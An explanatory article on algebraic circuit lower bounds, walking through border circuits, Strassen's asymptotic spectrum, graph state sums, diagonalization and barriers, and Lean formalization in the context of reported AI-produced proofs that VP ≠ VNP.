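Both lower bounds also hold for border circuits, which need only come arbitrarily close to a polynomial. A border circuit may use constants that depend on an extra quantity ε, such as ε² or 1/ε. For a polynomial f, its output must have the form

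f + ε·g₁ + ε²·g₂ + …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are any polynomials in the same variables. As ε approaches 0, the output approaches f. This definition treats ε as a formal symbol, so it also makes sense in finite fields, where no number is "close" to another.

For example, a product can approximate a sum:

((1 + εx)(1 + εy)(1 + εz) − 1)/ε = x + y + z + ε(xy + xz + yz) + ε²xyz

For x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, the exact sum is 6. The expression on the left gives 6.1106 when ε = 0.01 and about 6.0011 when ε = 0.0001. The circuit multiplies by 1/ε, which is undefined at ε = 0, so the error cannot be removed by setting ε to 0.

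Every exact circuit is also a border circuit that doesn't use ε, so a lower bound for border circuits is at least as strong as the same bound for exact ones, and it could be much stronger. Over the real numbers, one can turn a border circuit into an exact circuit by running copies of it with different values of ε and combining their outputs so that the unwanted terms cancel. In the example, the error contains ε and ε², so three copies are enough. In general, if the output contains powers up to εᵏ, this method needs about k + 1 copies. A small circuit can reach an exponentially high power of ε by repeated squaring, so the exact circuit may be exponentially larger than the border circuit.

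Faisal reports that Anthropic's bound also applies to these circuits, under the name "approximating circuits". 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report on both proofs, reports that OpenAI's bound covers them as well, although OpenAI's Lean version covers only exact circuits. Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture about the permanent and the determinant also allowed limits of this kind.

### How fast the bounds grow

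To compare the bounds numerically, suppose both unknown constants are 1 and logarithms are base 2. Anthropic's bound is then n^((log n)^(1/3)), and OpenAI's is n^((log n)^(1/4)). The table gives each as a power of n, next to two larger functions. The last of these, 2ⁿ, is roughly the size of the best known circuits for the permanent.

| Rows n | OpenAI's bound | Anthropic's bound | n^(log n) | Known upper bound, about 2ⁿ |
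|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | n^1.7 | n² | n⁸ | n³² |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | n² | n^2.5 | n¹⁶ | n^4096 |
| 2⁶⁴ | n^2.8 | n⁴ | n⁶⁴ | n^(2.9 × 10¹⁷) |
| 2^1000 | n^5.6 | n¹⁰ | n^1000 | n^(1.1 × 10²⁹⁸) |

At n = 2⁶⁴, the base-2 logarithm of n is 64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so Anthropic's bound is n⁴, or 2²⁵⁶. The fourth root is about 2.83, so OpenAI's bound is about 2¹⁸¹. Anthropic's bound is larger by a factor of about 2⁷⁵, or nearly 4 × 10²².

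The bounds are superpolynomial because their exponents grow without limit, so for any fixed k, each bound exceeds nᵏ when n is large enough. Anthropic's bound exceeds nᵏ once (log n)^(1/3) is greater than k, which means n is greater than 2^(k³). OpenAI's bound exceeds it once n is greater than 2^(k⁴). To rule out circuits of size n¹⁰, for example, Anthropic's bound needs n above 2^1000 and OpenAI's needs n above 2^10,000.

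With a smaller constant, that point still comes, but at a much larger n. If c were 1/10 instead of 1, Anthropic's bound would reach n⁴ when log n = 40³ = 64,000, instead of when log n = 64. Dividing the constant by 10 multiplies the required log n by 1,000 for Anthropic's bound and by 10,000 for OpenAI's.

The constants also affect which bound is larger at a given size. Whatever they are, Anthropic's bound is larger for large enough n, because 4/3 is greater than 5/4, but the exponents differ by only 1/12. If OpenAI's constant were twice Anthropic's, OpenAI's bound would be larger until (log n)^(1/12) reached 2, which happens when log n = 2¹² = 4,096, or n = 2^4096.

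Neither theorem improves on known lower bounds at sizes where anyone might compute a permanent. For 30 rows, with the constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound is about 320 operations, while the elementary bound of n²/2 is 450. Both theorems, like the conjecture, concern growth as n increases without limit.

### Between polynomial and exponential

The new bounds grow faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. A polynomial bound nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n), so its exponent is a fixed multiple of log n. The exponents in the new bounds, (log n)^(5/4) and (log n)^(4/3), eventually exceed any such multiple. They are still far smaller than n, the exponent in 2ⁿ, because n equals 2^(log n) and so grows faster than any fixed power of log n.

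The difference also shows up when n doubles. Doubling n always multiplies a polynomial such as n⁴ by the same factor, here 16. With the constant set to 1, it multiplies Anthropic's bound by about 41 starting from n = 2⁶⁴ and by about 10,000 starting from n = 2^1000, and this factor keeps increasing slowly as n grows. Doubling n squares the exponential 2ⁿ.

Both bounds also stay below n^(log n), which equals 2^((log n)²), because their exponents contain log n only to the powers 5/4 and 4/3. At n = 2⁶⁴, the exponent of 2 is 4,096 for n^(log n) and 256 for Anthropic's bound. Changing the constant cannot close this gap for large n, because (log n)² is larger than (log n)^(4/3) by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), which grows without bound.

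## How Claude's proof works

Claude proves the lower bound by contradiction, assuming that, however small the constant c, the permanent has circuits of size at most 2^(c · (log m)^(4/3)) for arbitrarily large m. Because the permanent is complete for VNP, every family in VNP would then have similarly small circuits at some large sizes. It is therefore enough to find one family in VNP that cannot have them.

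Fortnow writes that Claude's proof splits the problem into two cases using a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory of when one algebraic object can turn into another. A rank argument settles one case and diagonalization settles the other. Aaronson adds that a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening step comes before the diagonalization. Both wrote the day after the release, and Aaronson stressed how little he understood so far. A later paper, Huanyi Zhou's *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, identifies the polynomials involved and carries out a closely related rank argument in full. None of the three states exactly what Claude's proof compresses or what condition separates the two cases.

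### The asymptotic spectrum

Strassen developed the theory between 1986 and 1991, mainly to study matrix multiplication. It deals with tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed number of indices. A matrix is a tensor with two indices. A tensor with three indices corresponds to a polynomial in three groups of variables, in which the entry at position (i, j, k) is the coefficient of xᵢyⱼzₖ. The simplest examples are sums of r separate products:

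⟨r⟩ = x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂ + … + xᵣyᵣzᵣ

One tensor is a restriction of another if it results from replacing each variable with a linear combination of new variables from the same group. A restriction of ⟨r⟩ is a sum of r products, each multiplying a linear expression in the x variables by one in the y variables and one in the z variables. The rank of a tensor is the smallest r for which the tensor is a restriction of ⟨r⟩.

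A small tensor known as W shows why it helps to consider many copies at once:

W = x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁

A single W needs all three products. Written as a 2 × 2 matrix with a row for each x variable and a column for each y variable, W has rows (z₂, z₁) and (z₁, 0), and its determinant is −z₁². If W were a sum of two products, the determinant would be a constant times the product of their two z expressions. Both expressions would then have to be multiples of z₁, so z₂ could not appear in W, but it does.

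To combine several copies, multiply their polynomials together, using separate variables for each copy, and then treat each product of x variables as one new variable, and likewise for y and z. Written out, n combined copies of W have 3ⁿ products. But two products are enough to approximate W:

((x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂)(z₁ + εz₂) − x₁y₁z₁)/ε = W + ε(x₁y₂z₂ + x₂y₁z₂ + x₂y₂z₁) + ε²x₂y₂z₂

Combining n copies of the left side takes 2ⁿ products, and the errors contain powers of ε from 1 to 2n. As with border circuits, adding up 2n + 1 versions with different values of ε and suitable weights cancels the errors. The exact result therefore takes (2n + 1) · 2ⁿ products. Ten copies of W take 21,504 products this way instead of 59,049. Because 2n + 1 grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, each additional copy multiplies the number of products by a factor that approaches 2 as n grows.

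Computing n copies of W takes at least 2ⁿ products, or a factor of 2 per copy, because W has rank 2 when written as an ordinary matrix. The matrix has a row for each x variable and a column for each pair of a y and a z variable. The row for x₁ has a 1 at (y₁, z₂) and another at (y₂, z₁), and the row for x₂ has a 1 at (y₁, z₁), so the two rows are independent. The rank of this matrix is called a flattening rank. Flattening ranks multiply when copies combine, so n copies have flattening rank 2ⁿ. Restriction never increases flattening rank, and ⟨r⟩ has flattening rank r, so n copies of W can be a restriction of ⟨r⟩ only if r is at least 2ⁿ.

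The asymptotic spectrum is the set of all measures that assign a nonnegative number to every tensor and have four properties. They give ⟨1⟩ the value 1, never increase under restriction, multiply when tensors combine, and add when two tensors with separate variables are placed side by side. Strassen's duality theorem states that these measures determine which conversions between large powers of tensors are possible. One can make n copies of S from n copies of T, plus a number of extra copies of T that is negligible compared with n, exactly when every measure is at least as large for T as for S.

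A single measure can therefore rule out a conversion. The calculation above showed that ⟨2⟩ can be converted into W using about one copy of ⟨2⟩ per copy of W. All the flattening ranks are 2 for both tensors, so they don't rule out the reverse conversion at that rate. But another of Strassen's measures is 3/2^(2/3), about 1.89, on W (Vrana and Zuiddam 2026, *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*). Every measure is 2 on ⟨2⟩, so the reverse conversion is impossible at that rate, and n copies of W yield only about 1.89ⁿ separate products.

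The theorem also implies the converse, that a conversion exists whenever no measure forbids it, even if nobody knows how to write it down. Vrana and Zuiddam compare this to duality in linear programming. By analogy, if a trade is impossible, some consistent set of prices makes the goods on offer cheaper than the goods wanted.

The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the measures. For the multiplication of two 2 × 2 matrices, every flattening rank is 4, while the largest value of any measure is 2^ω, where multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. Early in November 2026, Vrana and Zuiddam noted that ω would be 2 if the measures constructed by then were the only ones. According to Zhou, OpenAI manuscripts of November 24 established that ω is 9/4, so some measure must have a value of about 4.76. The proof required new measures based on geometry,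 which also matter for circuits.

### Diagonalization and compression

Diagonalization builds an object that differs from every object on a list. Take a list of three polynomials:

- 4 + x + 2x²
- 1 + 7x²
- 3x + 5x²

The constant term of the first is 4, the coefficient of x in the second is 0, and the coefficient of x² in the third is 5. Adding 1 to each gives the coefficients of 5 + x + 6x². This polynomial differs from each polynomial on the list in at least one coefficient, so it is not on the list.

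This method uses one coefficient for every polynomial on the list, so it runs out of coefficients when the list contains everything that small circuits can compute. For example, a small circuit might have 20 variables and 1,000 steps over the field that contains only 0 and 1. Each step applies one of two operations to two of at most 1,021 inputs, so there are fewer than 2^21,000 such circuits. A polynomial in 20 variables has only about a million coefficients, not counting terms in which a variable occurs more than once.

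A version that needs fewer coefficients eliminates at least half of the remaining list with each one. The new polynomial's first coefficient is 0 or 1, whichever occurs less often as the first coefficient of the polynomials on the list, so at least half of them differ from the new one. Each later coefficient is chosen the same way, counting only the polynomials that still match the new one. After 21,000 coefficients, none still match.

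The resulting polynomial takes more than 1,000 steps to compute. However, it has at most 21,000 terms with at most 20 variables each, so 420,000 steps are enough. In general, diagonalizing against circuits of one polynomial size produces a polynomial with circuits of a somewhat larger polynomial size. That polynomial is still in VP, so this kind of diagonalization alone cannot separate VP from VNP.

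The same argument leads to a contradiction if circuits can be compressed too far. Suppose that every polynomial-size circuit, however large the power of n, had an equivalent description of at most n³ bits. These descriptions would cover only about 2^(n³) polynomials, and about n³ coefficients would be enough to construct a polynomial that differs from them all. That polynomial would have a circuit of about n⁴ steps, so by assumption it would also have a description of at most n³ bits. It would then be one of the polynomials it was built to avoid. Any hypothesis that implies such compression must therefore be false.

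Aaronson describes the proof as a compression followed by a diagonalization, which fits this pattern. The compression is almost all of the difficulty, since the diagonalization is routine. The compression probably uses the assumption that the permanent has small circuits, because that would replace exponentially long sums with short computations, but Aaronson does not explain how it works.

### Polynomials built from graphs

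According to Zhou, Claude's proof gets its lower bound from polynomials called state sums. A state sum is defined on a graph with k vertices, where each edge can take a label from 0 to q − 1. Each vertex has one variable for every possible combination of labels on its edges, so a labelling of the whole graph picks out one variable at each vertex. The product of these variables is one term, and the state sum adds up the terms for all labellings.

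For two vertices joined by one edge, the polynomial is x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ + …, with q terms. For a triangle with edge labels a, b and c, it is the sum of all products x(a, b)·y(b, c)·z(c, a). This sum is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product of three q × q matrices. With q = 2, the triangle's polynomial has 12 variables and eight products.

State sums are in VNP for much the same reason as the permanent. When q = 2, the labels themselves can serve as the extra variables. In the triangle, the factor for the first vertex is

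x(0, 0)·(1 − a)(1 − b) + x(0, 1)·(1 − a)b + x(1, 0)·a(1 − b) + x(1, 1)·ab

which equals x(0, 1) when a = 0 and b = 1, and similarly for the other settings. Multiplying the factors of all three vertices and summing over the eight settings of a, b and c gives the state sum. For larger q, several extra variables encode each label in binary.

The graphs are expanders. Each vertex of an expander has at most a fixed number of edges, but dividing the vertices into two parts, each with at least about a third of them, always cuts a number of edges proportional to k. A large random graph in which every vertex has three edges is almost always an expander. A long cycle is not, because cutting two edges can divide it in half.

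### The rank case

The state sum can also be flattened into a matrix by dividing the vertices into two sets, with rows for the variables on one side and columns for those on the other. If m edges cross the division, the matrix has rank qᵐ. In an expander, at least ck edges cross every balanced division, for some constant c, so the rank is at least q^(ck). If each vertex has three edges, there are kq³ variables, so the rank grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables as k and q increase.

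Large rank does not by itself rule out small circuits. For example, if x, y, u and v are groups of n variables each, and x·y means x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, then the polynomial (x·y)(u·v) takes only 4n − 1 steps to compute. Its rank is n² when x and u are on one side and y and v on the other, but only 1 when x and y are on one side and u and v on the other. This second division makes the polynomial easy to compute.

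Every small circuit contains products of this kind. A multiplication adds the degrees of its inputs, so one input has at least half the degree of the result. If the output has degree k, following the higher-degree input down from the output therefore reaches an intermediate result whose degree is between k/3 and 2k/3. (This requires each intermediate result to have terms of only one degree. A circuit can be converted to this form, which makes it about k² times larger.) Separating out the terms that use this result, then repeating the process with the rest, expresses the polynomial as a sum of products g·h. The sum has at most about as many products as the circuit has steps, and both factors in each product have between a third and two-thirds of the total degree.

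Each term of a state sum takes one variable from every vertex, either through g or through h, so we can group the terms by the set A of vertices that contribute through g. The terms for each A form a piece of the polynomial whose rank, across the division between A and the other vertices, is at most the number of products. If a circuit of size s computes the state sum, then the state sum is a sum of at most 2ᵏ pieces, each with rank at most about s across its own balanced division.

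Different pieces may use different divisions, so this is not yet a contradiction. For example, (x·y)(u·v) + (x·u)(y·v) has two pieces, each of rank 1 across a different division of the four groups of variables into pairs. When each group has n = 100 variables, a circuit of 799 steps computes the sum. But outside characteristic 2, the sum has rank at least 5,050 across every such division.

Zhou observes that the recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP need bounds that hold for different divisions at the same time, and that the proofs get these bounds using measures from the asymptotic spectrum. The aim is to find one measure that is small for every piece, whichever division it belongs to, and large for the whole state sum.

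Zhou builds such a measure from geometry and works with its logarithm, called a price. Each end of an edge has a position in space, and the edge's price is w times the distance between its ends, where w is the number of bits in a label, so that q = 2ʷ. Zhou gives each edge a direction perpendicular to all the others and puts its ends on opposite sides of the center, each at distance 1 from it. Every edge then has price 2w.

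For the piece that belongs to a set A, the proof next moves all the edge ends at vertices in A to a single point near the center, and all the other ends to a point opposite it. With only two positions left, the piece's score is the distance between them times the logarithm of its rank, which is at most about that distance times log s. Moving an edge end changes the score by at most w times the distance moved. If the two points are chosen well, these changes add up to slightly less than the full score of the state sum. The circuit must be large enough to make up the difference.

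The size of the difference comes from the sum of the original positions of all edge ends at vertices in A. An edge with both ends in A contributes two opposite vectors, which cancel, while an edge that crosses the division contributes one vector of length 1. In a cycle of four vertices, for example, two neighboring vertices share one edge, whose vectors cancel, and have two other edges that cross the division. These two edges contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the sum has length √2. If m edges cross, the sum has length √m. The best points lie in the direction of this sum, and the difference per unit of distance between them is then about w√m. In an expander, m is proportional to k for every balanced division, so log s must be at least of order w√k.

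### Where the exponent comes from

The calculation has an error term that determines how large w must be. The state sum may have up to 2ᵏ pieces, and adding them can increase the price by order k√(log k). Putting the two points farther apart reduces the effect of this increase but makes the estimate of the moves less accurate. With the best choice of distance, the total error in log s is of order k√w · (log k)^(1/4). This stays below the main term w√k only if w is at least of order k√(log k).

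If we ignore the factors of log k, labels of about k bits are enough. Each vertex has at most a fixed number of edges, so the number of variables N satisfies log N ≈ w ≈ k, up to a constant factor. The logarithm of the circuit size is therefore about

w√k ≈ (log N)^(3/2)

The exact bound in Zhou is slightly weaker, because it divides this exponent by (log log N)^(1/4). Transferring the bound to the permanent changes only the constant.

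Zhou's exponent of 3/2 is larger than the 4/3 in Claude's proof. The same arithmetic would give 4/3 if the labels needed about k^(3/2) bits instead of k, because k would then be about (log N)^(2/3), √k about (log N)^(1/3), and w√k about (log N)^(4/3). This is only a possible explanation, because Fortnow reports the exponent without deriving it and Zhou does not discuss where the two calculations differ.

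### How the two cases may fit together

A proof by cases can succeed without settling which case is true. For example, a classic proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives (√2)² = 2, which is rational. √2 to the power √2 is in fact irrational, but the proof does not depend on knowing this.

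Claude's proof may have a similar structure. Zhou's rank argument relies on a theorem that measures with the right geometric properties exist in ordinary Euclidean space. It comes from the OpenAI manuscripts of November 24, the day after Claude's proof appeared. Zhou notes that the theorem provides a "Flat hypothesis" that Claude's proof uses.

This suggests that the two cases are that the Flat hypothesis holds and that it fails. If it holds, the necessary measures exist and the rank argument applies. If it fails, the duality theorem could turn the lack of measures into unexpectedly efficient conversions between tensors, which could provide the compression that diagonalization needs. On this reading, the later theorem shows that the diagonalization case never occurs, but Claude's proof had to cover it because the theorem was not yet available. Zhou's route to VP ≠ VNP uses the theorem and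 needs no compression step. Fortnow does not name the hypothesis or explain how the spectrum produces the two cases, so the connection is an inference from the two accounts.

### Every field

The rank argument works in every characteristic largely because the state sum contains no fractions or signs. Each labelling has exactly one binary encoding and contributes one product with coefficient 1. No term appears twice, so nothing cancels in characteristic 2. In the flattened matrices, the crossing edges produce blocks that match each label with itself, and these blocks have the same rank over every field.

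This is not true of every polynomial. The example (x·y)(u·v) + (x·u)(y·v) with n = 100, split with x and v on one side and y and u on the other, has rank 5,050 in most characteristics but 4,950 in characteristic 2. Each of the 100 terms xᵢyᵢuᵢvᵢ occurs twice, so these terms vanish in characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

Strassen's duality theorem and the geometric measures that Zhou uses also work over any field. The last step uses completeness to transfer the lower bound from the state sums to the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and, outside characteristic 2, to the permanent.

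Diagonalization by counting circuits fails over an infinite field, because even a single arrangement of operations gives infinitely many circuits, one for each choice of constants. Equations can replace the counting. For example, a circuit that computes (cx + y)² for some constant c outputs c²x² + 2cxy + y². The coefficient a of x² and the coefficient b of xy satisfy b² = 4a for every value of c. The polynomial x² + 3xy + y² violates this equation, since 9 is not 4, so no choice of c produces it. More generally, if a circuit contains t constants, any t + 1 coefficients of its output satisfy some nonzero polynomial equation. There are only finitely many arrangements of a given size, so over an infinite field one can choose coefficients that violate every arrangement's equation at once.

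### Border circuits

The rank argument extends to border circuits because the rank of a matrix cannot increase in a limit. If the matrix for a polynomial f has rank r, then some r of its rows and r of its columns form a matrix with a nonzero determinant. An approximating circuit computes f + ε·g₁ + ε²·g₂ + … instead of f. The corresponding determinant equals the original one plus multiples of ε, so it is still nonzero, and the approximation has rank at least r. Zhou proves the state-sum bound directly for border circuits.

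The equations used for diagonalization also hold in the limit. If b² = 4a holds for every approximation of a polynomial, it holds for the polynomial itself. A polynomial that violates the equation therefore cannot be approximated by circuits with that arrangement either. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson says whether Claude's diagonalization uses such equations, or how its compression step handles approximating circuits.

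## OpenAI's proof, and how the two compare

OpenAI's paper is about 30 pages, less than half the length of Claude's. Aaronson outlines both proofs the same way, as a difficult "compression" or "shortening" followed by a diagonalization. The two proofs also appear to use the same polynomials. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* refers to the graph state sums in the recent separations of VP and VNP, citing three OpenAI manuscripts and one from Anthropic.

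Aaronson does not describe either step of OpenAI's proof in detail, but the outline and the final bound determine a good deal about how the steps must fit together.

### From assumption to contradiction

The proof ends in diagonalization, so it starts by assuming the opposite of its theorem, namely that for every constant c > 0, the n × n permanent has circuits of size at most 2^(c · (log n)^(5/4)) for arbitrarily large n.

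Under this assumption, circuits could compute some enormous sums in far fewer steps than the sums have terms. Suppose a polynomial in VNP is a sum over all settings of 1,000 extra variables, and is a projection of a permanent with 65,536 rows. The sum has 2^1,000 terms. With the constant set to 1, the assumption would allow a circuit to compute it in 2³² steps, because log n is 16 and 16^(5/4) is 32. A compression step could use this reduction to replace large circuits with much shorter descriptions.

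The compression can be modest. Diagonalizing against all descriptions of at most B bits produces a polynomial in n variables with a circuit of about n(B + 1) steps. This is a contradiction if every circuit of that size has a description of at most B bits. In the earlier example with 20 variables, every circuit of 420,000 steps would have to be describable in 21,000 bits.

Counting shows that no method can do this for all circuits, so the compression step has to draw on the false assumption.

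### Why the exponent is 5/4

Each use of the assumption makes the circuits larger. If the permanent had circuits of size n², using this twice would turn n into n⁴, which is still polynomial. With the weaker assumption, each use raises the logarithm of the size to the power 5/4. Starting from a logarithm of 10,000, the first use gives 100,000 and the second gives about 1.8 million. A proof by contradiction works only if the compression saves more than this growth adds. This is one reason such arguments often give bounds far below an exponential.

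The state sums suggest a more specific explanation. In Zhou's rank argument, the logarithm of the circuit size needed for a state sum with k vertices and w-bit labels is about w√k, while the logarithm of the number of variables N is about w. The final bound therefore depends on how many vertices the argument can handle for a given label length. The table shows the effect for 10,000-bit labels, ignoring constants and factors of log k.

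| Label length the argument needs | Largest number of vertices | Lower bound | Exponent of log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| k bits | 10,000 | N^100 | 3/2 |
| k^(3/2) bits | 464 | N^21.5 | 4/3 |
| k² bits | 100 | N^10 | 5/4 |

The first row is Zhou's bound, and the second matches Claude's exponent. OpenAI's exponent would follow if its argument needed labels of about k² bits, or if it used labels of k bits with a weaker estimate, w · k^(1/4) instead of w√k. The exponent alone is not enough to tell which of these is the case, or to rule out that the loss occurs in the compression.

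### Similar outline, different steps

The press accounts disagree with Aaronson about how similar the proofs are. 新智元 says the proofs use different methods and have different lengths and bounds. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, says they share some ideas but differ at some key steps.

| | Claude's proof | OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|
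| Polynomials | State sums of graphs | State sums of graphs |
| Argument | Two cases: a rank argument in one, compression and diagonalization in the other | Compression, then diagonalization |
| Length | 70 pages | About 30 pages |
| Exponent of log n in the bound | 4/3 | 5/4 |
| Fields | Every field, using the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in characteristic 2 | Every characteristic except 2 |
| Border circuits | Covered | Covered |

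The newspaper's version fits the evidence best. 新智元 does not name a step where the proofs diverge, and the differences in length and bound don't show that they take different routes. A single weaker estimate could lower the exponent from 4/3 to 5/4. Claude's paper also covers characteristic 2, which may account for some of the extra pages.

The two proofs share an overall structure, and their clearest difference in method is the division into cases. Fortnow describes this division as the central move of Claude's proof, but Aaronson's outline of OpenAI's proof doesn't include one. If OpenAI's proof has only one case, its compression must work without an extra hypothesis about tensors, which would be a substantial difference.

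Some of the resemblance may come from shared sources. 新智元 reports that Claude's paper has more than a hundred references, from a 1918 paper by G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan to a recent OpenAI manuscript.

### Past the natural proofs barrier

A natural proof gives an efficient test for hardness that a substantial fraction of all functions pass. Aaronson expects both arguments to evade the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization, and the example with 20 variables shows why. Over the field containing only 0 and 1, diagonalization fixes 21,000 coefficients. Any polynomial with those coefficients needs more than 1,000 steps, but only a tiny fraction of polynomials have them.

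Checking the coefficients is quick, but only one polynomial in 2^21,000 passes. A test can be natural only if the fraction that passes is at least about one over a fixed power of the number of coefficients. There are roughly a million coefficients here, so even if that power were the cube, about one polynomial in 2^60 would have to pass, a far larger fraction than actually does.

A polynomial would pass a different test if no circuit of 1,000 steps computes it. Almost every polynomial would pass, because there are 2^1,048,576 polynomials and fewer than 2^21,000 such circuits. However, the obvious way to run this test is to check every circuit, which is far too slow.

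The same difficulty arises over infinite fields, where diagonalization uses equations. Each arrangement of operations has an equation that all its outputs satisfy. Multiplying these equations gives a single test that is zero on every polynomial with a small circuit and nonzero on almost all others. But the product has a factor for every arrangement, so computing it this way takes a circuit much larger than the list of coefficients.

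Aaronson's explanation does not extend to rank arguments, which are usually algebraically natural. One of the two cases in Claude's proof relies on a rank argument, and Zhou's proof has no diagonalization. The measures in Zhou's proof may be too hard to compute to count as an efficient test, since they are defined using arbitrarily large powers of a tensor. Alternatively, the barrier may be weaker for arithmetic circuits than for Boolean ones, as the evidence for an algebraic barrier was already mixed.

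### Why neither proof needs geometric complexity theory

Geometric complexity theory is an approach to separating the permanent from the determinant by comparing their symmetries. Because the permanent is VNP-complete, a proof can avoid this comparison by working with any convenient family in VNP, such as state sums. The permanent enters only at the end, and the proof does not need the determinant.

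Fortnow writes that Claude's proof uses "essentially no algebraic geometry". Aaronson says both papers take a more direct route to the lower bound than Mulmuley's program did.

The result still bears on that program. The bounds cover border circuits, so the permanent lies outside the determinant's set, even with limits included, unless the determinant has superpolynomial size. Polynomial equations describe this set exactly, so some equation must hold throughout the set and fail for the permanent. A circuit lower bound doesn't identify that equation or show whether counting representations, the method Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to use, could detect it. Fortnow declined to predict what the proof means for the program's future.

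### The relativization question

An older barrier applies to diagonalization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. They showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. A proof that works the same way with every oracle therefore cannot settle P versus NP, and ordinary diagonalization arguments are of this kind.

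Aaronson wrote that there is probably an explanation for how the new arguments evade an algebraic version of this barrier, but that he could not yet give it. The first commenter on his post asked whether an algebraic version exists.

Giving arithmetic circuits an extra type of gate produces such a version. The gates are defined in order of size, so that each one takes a description of a circuit made from smaller gates and adds up that circuit's outputs over all 0-1 settings of its extra variables. The definition must also limit the degree of these circuits. A single gate can then compute any sum of the kind that defines VNP, so VP and VNP are equal for circuits with these gates. Any proof that VP ≠ VNP must therefore contain a step that fails when the gates are available.

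The final diagonalization still works when circuits have the extra gates, because the number of possible arrangements is still limited and the same counting applies. In a proof with the outline that Aaronson describes, the failure must therefore come earlier, in the compression or in the use of completeness. Valiant's completeness construction turns additions and multiplications into pieces of a network, but it has no piece for an arbitrary new gate.

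The rank argument fails where it requires an intermediate result with between a third and two-thirds of the full degree. An extra gate could go directly from single variables to the full degree, in which case no such result would exist.

### Work since November 23

Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told *New Scientist* that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, as 张 reports. He added that the range of the new tools needs further study. Some follow-up work on this appeared within days.

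Zhou's paper includes a short way to derive VP ≠ VNP without an explicit bound. For each number of vertices k, it considers state sums in which edges may have different numbers of labels. If n is the largest number of variables at any vertex, some of these state sums need circuits of size about n^(c√k), for a fixed constant c and arbitrarily large n.

Suppose that VP = VNP. Then all these polynomials have circuits of size at most (kn)^C, with the same constant C for every k. For fixed k, this grows only like n^C, so choosing k large enough that c√k exceeds C gives a contradiction. For example, if C were 20 and c were 1/2, any k above 1,600 would do.

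The exponents are small for small graphs. For a triangle with q labels on each edge, every vertex has n = q² variables, and the best circuits have size about q^(9/4), which is n^(9/8). The separation requires only that the exponents grow without limit as the graphs get larger.

Zhou also bounds how much might be gained by replacing state sums with other polynomials that take one variable from each of k groups. Writing out every term of such a polynomial gives a circuit of size about n^k. Zhou proves that, whatever the coefficients, the exponent needed is at most of order k/√(log k) and is less than twice the largest exponent for state sums. The gap between √k and k/√(log k) is still wide, so much better bounds for state sums may be possible.

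Better explicit bounds have also followed. Zhou credits a separate OpenAI manuscript with a lower bound of

exp(Ω((log m)² / (log log m)²))

which comes close to m^(log m). The table compares it with the other bounds, with every constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2.

| Size n | OpenAI, November 23 | Claude, November 23 | Zhou | Separate OpenAI manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | n^2.8 | n⁴ | n^5.1 | n^1.8 |
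| 2^1,000 | n^5.6 | n¹⁰ | n^17.8 | n^10.1 |
| 2^1,000,000 | n^31.6 | n^100 | n^473 | n^2,517 |

The separate manuscript's bound is the smallest of the four at n = 2⁶⁴, because dividing by (log log n)² reduces it more than the higher power of log n increases it. At n = 2^1,000,000 it is by far the largest, but still much smaller than n^(log n), which would be n^1,000,000.

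## What Lean checked

A formalization is a theorem and its proof written in Lean. Writing one is laborious because, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, Lean needs every step, including those a paper would skip as obvious. A computer can then check the whole argument, so nobody has to take any step on trust.

### From statement to kernel

A Lean theorem has a name, a statement and a proof. This one is complete:

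```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement comes after the colon and the proof comes after the `:=`. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. It proves the statement because Lean's definitions turn both sides into the same expression. A natural number in Lean is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, so 2 is the successor of the successor of 0. Adding 2 means taking the successor twice, so both sides reduce to 0 with the successor applied four times.

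For longer proofs, the writer usually gives Lean commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or split the argument into cases. Lean uses them to build a proof term, an expression that contains the complete argument. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof that one statement implies another is a function that turns any proof of the first into a proof of the second. The function that swaps the two members of a pair therefore proves that "A and B" implies "B and A".

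A small program called the kernel checks the proof term. In this example, it confirms that the function returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A. It checks the parts of a long proof in the same way. Errors in the tactics, or by the person or AI model using them, do not cause Lean to accept a wrong proof, because the kernel rejects any term that does not prove the statement.

A writer can also leave a gap by typing `sorry` in place of a proof, as overreacted's introduction to Lean, *The Math Is Haunted*, demonstrates. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, so it exposes any such gap. The university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* recommend it for this purpose.

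A finished proof normally depends on at most three axioms:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` allows different expressions to stand for one object, as 1/2 and 2/4 stand for the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any nonempty collection, even if there is no rule for picking one.

Together they imply that every statement is either true or false. The earlier proof about √2 needs this when it splits into a rational and an irrational case.

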